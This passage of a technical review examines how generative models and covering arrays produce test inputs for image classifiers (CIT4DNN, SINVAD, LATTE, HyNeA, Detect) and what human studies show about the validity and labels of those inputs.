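| First dimension: bin 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| First dimension: bin 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| First dimension: bin 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The table has a cell for every pair of bins in the first two dimensions. Every number appears exactly once in each row and each column, so the pictures also cover every pair that involves the third dimension. Testers call this arrangement a covering array.

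Sixteen random vectors would cover only about 31 of the 48 pairs on average. Each vector misses a given pair with probability 15/16, so all sixteen miss it with probability (15/16)¹⁶ ≈ 0.36.

### Generating the rare pictures

*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) uses the measure to generate test inputs. It builds a covering array, draws a latent vector from the bins in each row and decodes the vector into an image. The resulting test set covers every possible combination of t bins by construction.

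Equally probable bins alone produce few rare pictures, because even the outermost of four bins holds a quarter of all vectors. CIT4DNN finds rare pictures by how far their vectors lie from the origin. In a standard normal distribution, these distances follow the chi distribution, so the fuzzer can calculate a range of distances that contains only a chosen small share of vectors. It then builds a covering array for that range.

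Dola and colleagues illustrate this in two dimensions with distances between 2.898 and 3.255. Suppose one row of the array asks for a first coordinate between −0.67 and 0 and a second above 0.67. A first draw might be (−0.3, 1.2), which is only 1.24 from the origin. CIT4DNN then passes the limits to a constraint solver, using a for the square of the first coordinate and b for the square of the second:

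0 < a ≤ 0.45, 0.45 ≤ b ≤ 10.6, 8.4 ≤ a + b ≤ 10.6

Working with squares avoids square roots and makes the constraints linear, which solvers handle efficiently. The solution a = 0.04 and b = 9 gives the vector (−0.2, 3), at a distance of 3.01. CIT4DNN uses the same method for a small region near the origin, because in a space with many dimensions hardly any vectors fall there either.

The array depends only on the number of dimensions, the number of bins, t and the distance range, so the same array works for any dataset whose VAE has the same number of dimensions. Swapping the array's columns gives another valid array, so the fuzzer can produce a second test set with almost no extra computation. A row of nine bins in which one value occurs twice has 9!/2 = 181,440 different orders. Dola and colleagues give 362,879, apparently because they subtracted the duplicates incorrectly, but either number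 is far more than a developer needs.

### What CIT4DNN found

In most experiments, Dola and colleagues divided each dimension into 20 bins and covered every combination of bins for any three dimensions. That takes at least 20³ = 8,000 pictures, and CIT4DNN's arrays had between about 13,500 and 29,700 rows. The datasets were MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, TaxiNet (pictures of a runway taken from an aircraft) and Udacity (a driving simulator).

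CIT4DNN's advantage over random sampling was clearest in the rarest region, which holds about one in 10,000 vectors. The random sampler had an hour to cover the same combinations.

| Dataset | CIT4DNN: tests and time | Random vectors drawn in one hour | Of these, in the rare region | Combinations covered at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16,100 in 74 s | 1.5 billion | 158,000 | 88% |
| FashionMNIST | 18,400 in 110 s | 1.3 billion | 132,000 | 93% |
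| SVHN | 29,700 in 481 s | 543 million | 53,900 | 97% |

In the common region, which holds 99% of the vectors, random sampling also reached full coverage. On MNIST it needed 100,000 pictures and 137 seconds, compared with 14,600 pictures and 15 seconds for CIT4DNN. A network can classify the extra pictures quickly, so using fewer pictures matters mainly if people have to inspect the results.

Dola and colleagues also compared CIT4DNN with DeepHyperion-CS, a fuzzer that relies on features chosen by people, which for MNIST are brightness, orientation and the number of pen movements. The researchers placed both fuzzers' digits on maps of two features at a time, counted the filled cells and measured how sparse the coverage was. CIT4DNN's common and rare tests together did better on both measures after less than two minutes than DeepHyperion-CS did after an hour. Raising t from 1 to 3 improved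 diversity more than raising the number of bins from 4 to 20.

SINVAD, which searches a VAE's latent space for failures, found 842 in the common region of MNIST in five hours, more than the 671 in one CIT4DNN test set. A second version of the array, with its columns swapped, brought CIT4DNN's total to 1,339 in 50 seconds. CIT4DNN found more failures than SINVAD on the other two datasets, and more than 50 times as many in a rare region that SINVAD was not designed to target.

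The next table shows how failures varied with rarity. A test counts as a failure if two networks trained for the same task disagree on it.

| Dataset | Failures in the common region | Failures in the rarest region |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 768 of 14,658 (5.2%) | 3,145 of 16,073 (19.6%) |
| FashionMNIST | 4,341 of 17,777 (24.4%) | 4,953 of 18,366 (27.0%) |
| SVHN | 5,537 of 29,702 (18.6%) | 7,320 of 29,717 (24.6%) |
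| TaxiNet | 1,739 of 13,504 (12.9%) | 2,626 of 15,446 (17.0%) |
| Udacity | 1,567 of 26,028 (6.0%) | 1,559 of 26,071 (6.0%) |

Dola and colleagues conclude that failures become denser as inputs become rarer, but the evidence is strong only on MNIST, and there was no increase on Udacity. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) argues that CIT4DNN doesn't target a network's weaknesses and that rare inputs may not expose them. The Udacity result supports that objection.

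Some of the increase on MNIST may also come from less realistic images. Dola and colleagues checked realism only in the common region, where the tests were as realistic as random samples from the same VAE. They expect images too far out in the distribution to stop resembling the training data, but had not yet established where that happens. This is the same conflict as in Learn&Fuzz, except that here it is controlled by distance from the origin.

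Full coverage is measured in the VAE's latent space, not over the images a network will receive. Using features from a network trained on ImageNet, the researchers calculated the share of real test images that had at least one generated image nearby. With the VAE they chose for CIT4DNN, the share was 75% for MNIST, 57% for FashionMNIST, 77% for SVHN and only 27% for Udacity. A covering array can't cover the remaining images if the VAE can't generate them.

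### Finding the right label

A fuzzer that uses a GAN like FuzzGAN's can take the class it requests as the expected label, but that label is wrong whenever the generator draws something else. Odena and colleagues ran their GAN's ImageNet pictures through Inception, an existing classifier, which assigned the requested label to only 10.1% of them. At the same resolution, Inception classified about 81% of real training photographs correctly. A fuzzer using the requested class as the expected label would have recorded nearly 90% of the generated pictures as Inception failures, although the generator was probably at fault in most cases.

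That GAN dates from 2016, and handwritten digits are much easier to generate than a thousand kinds of object. But the same experiment suggests that wrong labels and low diversity occur together. Among the classes whose generated pictures were very uniform, 74% had an accuracy of 1% or less.

Adding a testing goal can make the label less reliable. The class loss rewards pictures that the discriminator classifies as a 7, while the testing term rewards pictures that the network under test classifies as something else, so training favours pictures on which the two classifiers disagree. The fuzzer has found a genuine failure if the discriminator is right, but if the picture really looks like a 1, the network under test is right and the oracle is wrong.

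CIT4DNN's VAE has no class input, so the fuzzer relies on disagreement between two networks to detect failures. For the two datasets where the networks output an angle instead of a class, it records a failure if the angles have opposite signs and differ by more than 5% of the output range.

Suppose network A is wrong on 60 of 1,000 generated digits and network B on 70. Both are wrong on 30 of the same digits, and give the same wrong answer on each. The networks then disagree on the 30 digits that only A gets wrong and the 40 that only B gets wrong. A developer testing A would have to inspect all 70 pictures to find 30 of A's mistakes, and would miss the other 30. Shared mistakes are especially likely on rare inputs, because both networks learned from the same training set and have the same gaps. If that set contains no barred sevens, both may read one as a 4.

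Two networks can also disagree when neither is clearly wrong. On real test pictures, they can disagree only where at least one is mistaken, so their rate of disagreement can't exceed the sum of their error rates. For the networks in the table above, this limit is 2.4% on MNIST, 14.2% on FashionMNIST and 8.3% on SVHN. The networks disagreed on 5.2%, 24.4% and 18.6% of CIT4DNN's tests from the common region, although these are supposed to be ordinary pictures.

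The generated tests must therefore be harder than real ones in some way. They may contain more unusual combinations of features, which the fuzzer is meant to find. But a VAE trained without labels can also decode a vector between the fours and the nines into a shape halfway between the two digits. If one network classifies this shape as a 4 and the other as a 9, the fuzzer records a failure even though the image has no correct label.

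## What changes when a seed is mutated inside a generative model?

Mutating a seed inside a generative model changes its latent vector, a learned description of the picture, instead of its pixels. A small change to this vector can tilt a digit or thicken a stroke, which would otherwise take many coordinated pixel changes. Many tools that researchers describe as generative work this way, but they still need a starting point. Some encode a test picture, and others draw a latent vector at random. They then alter the vector, decode it and run the network under test on the result.

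A random vector serves much the same purpose as a seed, since the tool alters the picture generated from the vector and compares the network's outputs before and after. It isn't a seed, though, because nobody has labelled that picture.

### The basic step

The simplest alteration adds noise to the latent vector z:

z′ = z + σ · ε

Each coordinate of ε comes from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets the size of the step. With z = (0.5, −1.2), σ = 0.1 and ε = (0.8, −0.3), the new vector is (0.58, −1.23). The decoder turns it into a picture slightly different from the first.

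Random steps alone would rarely lead to an error, so the tool keeps the steps that bring the network closer to one. A simple fitness for a picture of class c is the gap between the probability of c and that of its strongest rival:

gap(z) = p_c − max p_j, over all classes j other than c

For a picture of a 7, suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.90 to "7" and 0.06 to "1", a gap of 0.84. If a mutant lowers the gap to 0.45, the tool continues from that mutant and discards the next one if it raises the gap to 0.60. Once the gap is negative, the network gives a different label. This search needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients.

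Many steps in one direction can take the vector far from any the decoder was trained on, and the decoder may then produce an unrecognisable picture. One remedy is clamping, in which the developer records the lowest and highest value of each coordinate over the training pictures. The tool then moves any value outside that range to the nearer limit. If a coordinate ranged from −2.9 to 3.1, a value of 3.4 becomes 3.1.

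Clamping limits each coordinate separately, so the vector as a whole can still be very unusual. In a 100-dimensional latent space, clamping can allow a vector with every coordinate at 3. That vector is at a distance of 30 from the origin, while nearly all vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution are at a distance of about 10.

### From SINVAD to Mimicry

SINVAD (2020) encodes an image with a VAE, searches the latent space and decodes the results. Kang, Feldt and Yoo describe it at greater length in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (2024). When they searched over raw pixels, they got images that looked like static, but searching the latent space produced realistic ones.

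Kang and colleagues also use SINVAD to look for pictures on the boundary between two classes, including some that also confuse people. Such a picture has no clear label, but it can show which classes the network tends to mix up. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled training data, SINVAD's tests revealed the problem sooner than the standard test set did.

Dunn and colleagues' feature perturbations (2021) change activations inside a generative model but keep them within the range observed beforehand. SINVAD sets no such limit.

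Mimicry and AdapFuzzer use a GAN instead of a VAE. Mimicry relies on StyleGAN, which converts the random vector z into an intermediate vector w and then uses w to control every layer of the generator. According to Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Mimicry draws one vector, generates a picture from it and records the network's second most likely class. It then draws a second vector for that class and searches for a mix of the two vectors that brings the picture to the boundary between the classes. In their experiments, the search tried 100 mixtures in each of 25 rounds, and one test input took up to 2,700 runs of the network.

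### One step towards another class

LATTE replaces the long search with a single step. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, give each seed a set of anchors, which are pictures from other classes. LATTE picks another class at random, picks one picture from it, and moves the seed's latent representation part of the way towards the anchor's. If the line between them has ten equal segments, the new point is

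Z_mut = Z_seed + (E/10) · (Z_anchor − Z_seed)

where E is the number of segments covered. The default is E = 3. Each pair of a seed and an anchor gives one test input, so a seed paired with 1,000 anchors gives 1,000 inputs.

LATTE uses a vector-quantised VAE (VQ-VAE) with a codebook of 512 learned vectors. The encoder converts an image into a grid of vectors. A quantiser replaces each vector with the nearest codebook entry, and the decoder generates an image from these entries.

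In a toy example, the grid has two positions, each holding a single number, and the codebook contains only 0 and 1. The quantiser turns the seed (0.1, 0.4) into (0, 0) and the anchor (0.9, 0.9) into (1, 1). A step three tenths of the way from the seed to the anchor gives (0.34, 0.55), which becomes (0, 1). The first position keeps the seed's entry and the second takes the anchor's, so the step changes some parts of the picture completely and leaves others as they were.

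Duan and colleagues argue that quantisation keeps the result close to real pictures. Quantisation does ensure that the decoder receives only codebook entries it was trained on, but the combination may not have occurred in training. For example, the top of a 7 next to the crossbar of a 4 could decode into something that is neither digit.

The evaluation of LATTE used ten networks, five datasets and two oracles. The single-model oracle records a failure if a network gives different answers for the seed and the new image. The multi-model oracle records a failure if two networks disagree on the new image. LATTE was compared with Mimicry only under the single-model oracle, and with CIT4DNN, which covers combinations of latent values, only under the multi-model oracle.

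The researchers used 100 correctly classified seeds per network for the single-model comparison. They give the test budget as 10,000 per seed in some places and 10,000 in total in another, so the counts are easiest to read as failures per 10,000 tests.

| Network | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-4 | 322 | 2,451 | 2,982 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 298 | 2,314 | 2,875 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 684 | 4,287 | 5,513 |
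| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 612 | 4,062 | 4,802 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 942 | 5,614 | 6,137 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 815 | 5,429 | 6,284 |

LATTE's lead over Mimicry is between 9% and 29%, and the difference in speed is larger. LATTE took about 9 seconds to generate 10,000 tests on the smaller images and just over 50 seconds on ImageNet, while Mimicry took roughly four times as long. LATTE is faster because it doesn't run the tested network during generation, so it can decode many images at once. A developer could also reuse the same images to test a second network.

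In the multi-model comparison, LATTE's lead was much larger.

| Dataset | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 264 | 718 | 2,756 |
| FashionMNIST | 676 | 2,696 | 4,726 |
| SVHN | 738 | 2,463 | 4,991 |

LATTE's failures also covered more kinds of wrong answer, partly because its anchors are designed to pull each seed towards every other class in turn.

### Has the network failed, or has the digit changed?

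The LeNet-4 network in these experiments classifies 99.04% of real test digits correctly, but its answer changed on about 30% of LATTE's pictures. The network may be far more fragile than its accuracy suggests. However, LATTE moves every seed towards another class, so some of the pictures may show a different digit or no digit at all. The single-model oracle would still count the changed answers on those pictures as failures.

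Duan and colleagues accept that a changed answer isn't proof of an error. They interpret it as a sign of instability, meaning that the network is too sensitive to a small change in meaning. This interpretation still requires the change to be small, so they measured it with DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels. DINOv2 converts each picture x into a vector of features φ(x), and the semantic drift is

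d = 1 − cosine similarity of φ(seed) and φ(mutant)

A picture that hasn't changed has a drift of 0.

| Tool | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 0.112 | 0.103 | 0.066 |
| SINVAD | 0.135 | 0.124 | 0.093 |
| Mimicry | 0.159 | 0.142 | 0.114 |

By these figures, LATTE's images stay closer to their seeds than the other tools' images do, although the gaps between tools are smaller than the spread within each tool, which is about 0.05. A low drift score doesn't show that the seed's label still fits. Two short strokes turn a 3 into an 8, and a general-purpose vision network may score the two images as very similar. People would have to look at the images to check the labels.

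Two further results leave the question open. On MNIST, the network was less certain about LATTE's pictures than about those of the other tools. Duan and colleagues had hoped to reach such uncertain regions, but a picture halfway between two digits would produce the same uncertainty. When they raised E from 1 to 5, failures rose and began to level off at 3 or 4, while the drift kept growing, to about 0.29 on MNIST at E = 5. This series starts at one step, so it doesn't show how many answers change only because the VQ-VAE redraws the seed imperfectly. The paper also gives two different counts for LeNet-5 at E = 3, 2,875 in the main comparison and over 4,300 in this series.

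The multi-model oracle doesn't use the seed's label, but ambiguous images can still be a problem. As with CIT4DNN, the two MNIST networks disagreed far more often on generated digits than they can on real ones. They disagreed on 27.6% of LATTE's tests, but they can disagree on at most 2.29% of real digits, which is the sum of their error rates. Images that fall between two classes could explain this.

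LATTE grew out of ARGUS, which the same three researchers presented in 2025 in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation*. ARGUS interpolates between the seed and a picture of another class:

Z_adv = (1 − λ) · Z_seed + λ · Z_other

With λ = 0.3, this is the same point that LATTE reaches at E = 3. ARGUS adds two discriminators during training. One learns to tell interpolated latent representations from original ones, and the other does the same for the decoded pictures. This pushes the VQ-VAE to make interpolated and original versions harder to distinguish. The reported error rate reached about 62%, close to LATTE's highest. The discriminators push mutants to look realistic, but a realistic mutant can still belong to the anchor's class.

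### Steering a diffusion model

Diffusion models draw much better photographs than VAEs do, but they are slow, and a search like Mimicry's would need thousands of pictures for each test. HyNeA, the tool that Weissl and colleagues present, uses gradients to reduce that number. It adapts ControlNet, an existing method that attaches a second, trainable network to a diffusion model and leaves the model itself unchanged. HyNeA trains this second network afresh for every test input:

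1. Generate a starting picture from random noise, for example of the class "pizza", and check that the network under test recognises it.
2. Choose a wrong label as the target.
3. Feed the tested network's output into the second network, which adjusts the layers of the diffusion model while it removes noise.
4. Generate the picture again and calculate a loss.
5. Work out how the loss depends on the second network's weights and change them slightly.
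6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the tested network's answer changes.

The loss has two parts, the pixel distance from the starting picture X₀ and the cross-entropy for the target class t:

L = ‖X − X₀‖ − log p_t

The second part is 3.0 if the network gives the target a probability of 0.05, and 0.51 if the probability is 0.60. The first part penalises large changes, so it serves a similar purpose to the pixel limits in DeepHunter. The connections between the two networks start with zero weight, so the second network has no effect until training changes those weights.

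Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with Mimicry and with GIFTbench, which recombines a diffusion model's latent vectors and adds noise to them. For each of three networks, they collected 100 test inputs per method from ten ImageNet classes. The ranges in the table cover the three networks.

| | HyNeA | Mimicry | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that changed the answer | 100% | 82–95% | 100% |
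| New answer outside the first picture's top two classes | 0% | 12–52% | 75–84% |
| Structural similarity to the starting picture | 0.74–0.78 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.35–0.57 |
| Runs of the tested network per input | 17–25 | about 2,500 | 282–700 |
| Seconds per input | 64–98 | 109–121 | 190–213 |
| Original class still present, according to people | 79% | 29% | 46% |

The second row mostly reflects what each tool is designed for, since GIFTbench doesn't target a particular wrong answer. The saving in time is far smaller than the saving in runs, because HyNeA calculates gradients through every denoising step.

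The last row matters most for the oracle. Even with HyNeA, people did not confirm the original class for about one in five pictures, and some of those "failures" may have been correct answers. The figures come from only 20 usable responses, and GIFTbench supported two of the ten classes. Mimicry also used an older type of generator, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of HyNeA's steering from that of a better diffusion model.

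The task on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, was to change the network's prediction for an attribute such as eyeglasses. HyNeA succeeded every time and took 221 seconds per input. Mimicry took 52 seconds but succeeded in 1% of cases, because its generator had no "with glasses" class to steer the image towards. HyNeA doesn't need such a class, but like DeepXplore, it needs access to the tested network's internals.

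### Pulling the starting point towards the average

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, study a simpler control called truncation. It moves StyleGAN's intermediate vector w towards the average vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ · (w − w̄)

With ψ = 1, the vector does not change. With ψ = 0.6, w̄ = (0, 0) and w = (2, −1), the new vector is (1.2, −0.6). Lower values of ψ usually give pictures that are more typical, better drawn and more alike. Unlike clamping, which affects only vectors beyond a limit, truncation moves all of them.

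The researchers combined truncation with two ways of finding a failure. Style mixing blends the vector with one from a rival class, as Mimicry does, and uses a binary search to find the smallest blend that changes the network's answer. The first-flip method lowers ψ from 1 in small steps until the answer changes, without using a rival class.

The researchers also tried an adaptive version of style mixing. If a starting point fails the initial check at ψ = 1, perhaps because the digit is badly drawn, the tool lowers ψ until the picture passes instead of discarding the starting point. For each setting, they collected 25 failures, and two judges decided whether each picture was a valid example of its intended class. The table gives the number of pictures the judges accepted and the number of starting points the tool tried.

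| Setting | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style mixing, no truncation | 11 from 504 | 23 from 431 | 13 from 275 |
| Style mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 20 from 455 | 24 from 392 | 17 from 158 |
| Style mixing, adaptive | 15 from 161 | 22 from 169 | 13 from 255 |
| First flip | 19 from 499 | 25 from 93 | 16 from 266 |

Moderate truncation clearly helped on MNIST, raising the share of accepted pictures from 44% to 80%. But the pictures also became more alike. Their average LPIPS distance, which uses a network's features to measure how different two pictures look, fell from 0.194 to 0.152. On the other datasets, the gains in accepted pictures are small enough to be due to chance, since each percentage is based on 25 pictures.

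The adaptive version needed far fewer starting points on MNIST and FashionMNIST, but barely fewer on CIFAR-10. The search method that needed the fewest starting points per accepted picture also differed by dataset: adaptive style mixing on MNIST, first flip on FashionMNIST, and style mixing with a low, fixed ψ on CIFAR-10.

### Changing one feature at a time

A step towards an anchor or a rival class changes many features together, so if the network fails, it's unclear which feature caused the failure. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, which changes one setting at a time. StyleGAN derives several thousand such settings, called channels, from the vector w. A channel may control the frame of a pair of glasses, the height of the eyebrows or the lighting, though some channels affect two features at once.

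Detect draws a random starting point, generates a face and calculates how strongly each channel affects the tested network's score. It changes only the most influential channels in each layer. If changing one of them lowers the score by more than 40%, Detect passes the images before and after the change, with a map of the difference, to a vision-language model, which classifies the change as relevant or irrelevant to the task.

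For a network that detects glasses, this decision determines the oracle:

- If the change affects the glasses, the true label may have changed. Detect pushes the channel further until the network's answer flips, then asks the vision-language model for a new label.
- If the change affects something else, such as the eyebrows, the true label should be the same. A large drop in the score shows that the network relies on a feature it should ignore.

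Detect therefore addresses the problem that LATTE's single-model oracle leaves open, but the label then depends on another model. Chen and colleagues compared several such models with human annotators and found generally high agreement on new labels. Deciding whether a feature was relevant was harder.

Two glasses detectors tested with Detect had nearly the same accuracy, 99.70% for a ResNet50 and 99.17% for a vision transformer. For the ResNet50, 329 of 415 influential changes concerned the glasses. For the transformer, only 55 of 168 did, and the rest involved features such as face width and lighting. A developer who compared only accuracy would have missed this difference. A LATTE-style count of changed answers wouldn't explain it either, because it treats an answer changed by the lighting the same as one changed by the glasses.

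On the same task, Detect took 1.3 seconds per test, while Mimicry took 97 seconds. Detect's images were more similar to their seeds, with a structural similarity of 0.73 compared with 0.42 for Mimicry. Detect did less well on cars, where its tests ended further from the decision boundary than Mimicry's. Chen and colleagues suggest that an object detector may respond only to broader changes than a single channel can make.

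They also retrained the last layer of ResNet50 on a mixture of 80% original photographs and 20% generated ones. Its accuracy rose from 93.5% to 100% on held-out generated pictures and stayed at 99.7% on the normal test set. The same vision-language model labelled the generated pictures for both training and testing, so the rise to 100% partly measures agreement with that model.

### How much still depends on the starting point

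A learned latent space widens the range of inputs a fuzzer can reach from each seed. Brightening or rotating a plain 7 never adds a bar through its stem, but a step in latent space might, depending on its direction. LATTE moves a seed only towards anchors from other classes, so it never moves a plain 7 towards a barred one, even if the training set contains hundreds of barred 7s. A step towards a 4 could add a horizontal stroke by chance, but it could also turn the digit into a 4.

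With E fixed, LATTE can make only one picture from each pair of seed and anchor. From 100 seeds and 9,000 anchors, it can make at most 900,000 pictures, each three tenths of the way along a line that starts at one of the 100 seeds. Adding anchors gives more directions from those seeds but doesn't add starting points.

Experiments confirm that the starting point still matters, though less for some tools than others. In Duan and colleagues' comparison, LATTE found at least one failure from every seed and Mimicry from 98–99% of seeds. SINVAD found none from more than half of the seeds, although it also searched a latent space. In Merabishvili and colleagues' adaptive MNIST run, 12 of the 15 accepted failures came from starting points that had failed the initial check. A tool with a fixed ψ of 1 would have discarded those starting points.

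When Weissl and colleagues repeated the HyNeA experiment with five other sets of random starting points, neither the average running time nor the average similarity to the starting picture changed significantly. Each test input still depended on its starting picture, because the loss penalises any departure from it. For example, a run that begins with a pizza seen from above will probably end with one seen from above.

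Random starting points aren't limited by the gaps in a test set, but they seldom include rare pictures such as barred sevens. A developer who already has a picture of a barred seven can encode it with SINVAD or LATTE and test many variations of it. A plain GAN doesn't allow this because it has no encoder.

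## Which inputs do people recognise as valid and correctly labelled?

People recognise most test inputs from every kind of generator as valid, but they often disagree with the assumed label. Labels are most often correct when the input stays close to an image whose class is known. Small pixel changes therefore preserve labels better than a free search of a latent space, at least on the simple images where the two have been compared. Most of the evidence comes from two studies that paid hundreds of people to judge the images.

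### Five tools, judged by people

Riccio and Tonella tested five generators on MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet, with one classifier per dataset. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, while SINVAD and Dunn and colleagues' feature perturbations make their changes inside a generative model. DeepJanus converts a digit into a vector drawing, moves the control points of its strokes and turns the result back into pixels. Riccio and Tonella found no suitable vector model for photographs, so they left DeepJanus out of the ImageNet test.

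Each tool had to produce 100 failures for MNIST, 100 for SVHN and 20 for ImageNet, with no time limit. All the failures started from the digit 5 for MNIST and SVHN, and from pizza for ImageNet. Two people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then looked at each picture. For digits, they chose one of the ten classes or "not a handwritten digit/house number". For photographs, they chose pizza, the class the network had predicted, another real-world object or no real-world object.

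Riccio and Tonella counted a picture as valid if both assessors gave it a class, and as invalid if neither did. They dropped pictures on which the assessors disagreed. The "label kept" columns show how many of the valid pictures still belonged to the original class.

| Tool | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label kept | SVHN: valid | SVHN: label kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
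| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

DLFuzz, which adds noise to pixels, had the highest or joint highest validity on every dataset. This is not what one would expect if mutated images drifted away from the training distribution and generated ones did not. SINVAD's digits were just as recognisable on MNIST, but four in ten of the valid ones were no longer fives. On SVHN it produced convincing house numbers that nearly always showed a different digit from the original. The network classified many of these images correctly, but the oracle recorded its answers as failures.

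Developers need test images that are valid and still have the expected label. Among 100 SVHN failures from each tool, the number that met both conditions was at most about 41 for DeepXplore, 35 for DLFuzz, 28 for feature perturbations, 6 for SINVAD and 4 for DeepJanus. These are upper limits because two assessors could agree that an image showed a digit without agreeing on which digit it was.

DLFuzz's 50% on SVHN is odd, because changes as slight as those it makes on other datasets could hardly turn half of the fives into other digits. SVHN images are small, blurred and sometimes include parts of neighbouring digits, so people may misread many of them even unaltered. The paper doesn't report how often people misread unaltered SVHN images, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the tools.

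The ImageNet results are based on very few images. The two assessors agreed on only ten of SINVAD's 20 images and accepted six of those ten, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. Offering "pizza" as one of only two named classes may also have made people more likely to choose that label.

### Why a search for failures loses labels

Riccio and Tonella attribute SINVAD's poor results to its lack of limits on the generative model's values. Feature perturbations, which have such limits, did much better on SVHN and ImageNet. But on MNIST they preserved labels slightly less often than SINVAD, so the missing limits can't fully explain the results.

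Another cause is that these tools save a picture only if the network's output differs from the expected label. Suppose a tool makes 10,000 altered fives, 100 of which have turned into other digits, and the network classifies 99% of each group correctly. It misreads 99 of the 9,900 remaining fives and correctly classifies 99 of the 100 other digits. The tool reports all 198 as failures, but only half are mistakes by the network, even though 99% of the altered pictures are still fives.

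Testing a more accurate network increases the share of recorded failures that are really correct answers. With 99.9% accuracy, the same 10,000 pictures would yield about 10 real mistakes and 100 correct answers recorded as failures. An earlier human study by Riccio and Tonella similarly found that failures were more likely to be invalid when the tested network was of high quality. The percentages in the table therefore describe only the failures each tool saved. A tool that preserved the label in 58% of its saved failures may have preserved it in a much higher share of the pictures it didn't save.

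Small pixel changes rarely alter the shape of a digit, so people usually still recognise it as the same digit. DeepXplore makes stronger changes, and its lighting constraint turned some digits into almost entirely white or black pictures that nobody could read. Riccio and Tonella recommend that pixel-changing tools stop once a picture reaches a set distance from its seed.

Because DLFuzz's pictures stay close to their seeds, they test the network on little that is new. Riccio and Tonella regard such pictures as more useful for testing security than for testing ordinary behaviour, since cameras seldom produce this kind of noise. They suggest combining the approaches by creating new pictures with a generative model, filtering them, and using those that pass as seeds for a pixel-changing tool. Someone would still have to check the labels of the new seeds, because the available filters can't.

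### Where people and automated validators disagree

Riccio and Tonella gave the same pictures to two automated validators, which classify inputs as in-distribution or out-of-distribution. One was the VAE-based method of Dola and colleagues. The other, SelfOracle, comes from research on self-driving cars and rejects pictures that a VAE reconstructs badly. SelfOracle needs only the training pictures to set its threshold, and the researchers chose a threshold that should reject one in 10,000 of them.

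Both validators passed 35% of DeepXplore's MNIST pictures, whereas people accepted 81%. The difference is mainly due to the background. Every MNIST digit is on pure black, but DeepXplore can brighten any pixel, so many of its pictures, like the 3 with grey squares behind it, are easy to read but out-of-distribution.

The validators also accepted every DeepXplore picture that people rejected. The table covers the 93 pictures on which the two assessors agreed.

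| Validator's decision | People accepted | People rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Dola and colleagues' method: in-distribution | 10 | 18 |
| Dola and colleagues' method: out-of-distribution | 65 | 0 |
| SelfOracle: in-distribution | 15 | 18 |
| SelfOracle: out-of-distribution | 60 | 0 |

Filtering with Dola and colleagues' method would have raised the share of unrecognisable pictures in this test set from 19% (18 of 93) to 64% (18 of 28). Some of those 18 were probably almost black, and a VAE trained on images with black backgrounds can reconstruct such pictures easily.

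The figures for DLFuzz on MNIST are less reliable because two tables in the paper contradict each other. In one, Dola and colleagues' method accepts 37% of DLFuzz's 100 pictures and SelfOracle accepts 85%. In the other, they accept 40 and 99 of the 99 pictures on which people agreed, which is more than the first table gives for all 100. In both tables, SelfOracle accepts far more pictures than Dola and colleagues' method does.

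The same disagreement between validators and people is extreme for DeepJanus's house numbers, which are black-and-white outlines unlike photographs. One validator accepted none of the 100 images and the other accepted one. People recognised 61% of the images on which they agreed with one another.

On ImageNet, both validators passed every picture, including the six that people had rejected. ImageNet's photographs contain so many textures, edges and colours that a VAE trained on them can reconstruct almost anything made of the same elements. The SINVAD pictures that people rejected were incoherent patchworks of such elements. Dola and colleagues' method used CelebA as its foreign dataset, and CelebA's celebrity photographs share many features with ImageNet's. The VAE's scores for the two datasets overlapped heavily, so no threshold could separate them well.

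Riccio and Tonella report that the validators agreed with people 78% of the time and call this a good match. But people accepted most of the pictures, so a validator that accepted everything would have reached about 88% by the same calculation. The number of bad pictures the validators rejected is more useful. Excluding DeepJanus, whose pictures of house numbers were almost all rejected, people rejected 65 pictures. Dola and colleagues' method also rejected ten of these, and SelfOracle rejected none.

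Neither method checks the label. Both accepted all of SINVAD's SVHN pictures, though only 9% of the valid ones kept their label.

### One search with three generative models

SINVAD and feature perturbations use different search methods as well as different generative models, so comparing them doesn't show which model generates better tests. In a benchmark presented in April 2025, Maryam and colleagues used the same search for a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model. The five tasks were MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet classes, teddy bear and pizza.

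For each model and task, the researchers prepared 100 starting latent vectors and ran a separate search from each one whose picture the classifier recognised. The starting vectors were encoded test pictures for the VAE and random vectors combined with a requested class for the other two models. A genetic algorithm made 25 altered copies of the starting vector and kept changing them, with clamping, until the classifier's answer changed or 250 rounds had passed. The researchers tried a small initial step and one ten times larger. They recruited 364 assessors, and two people again looked at each picture.

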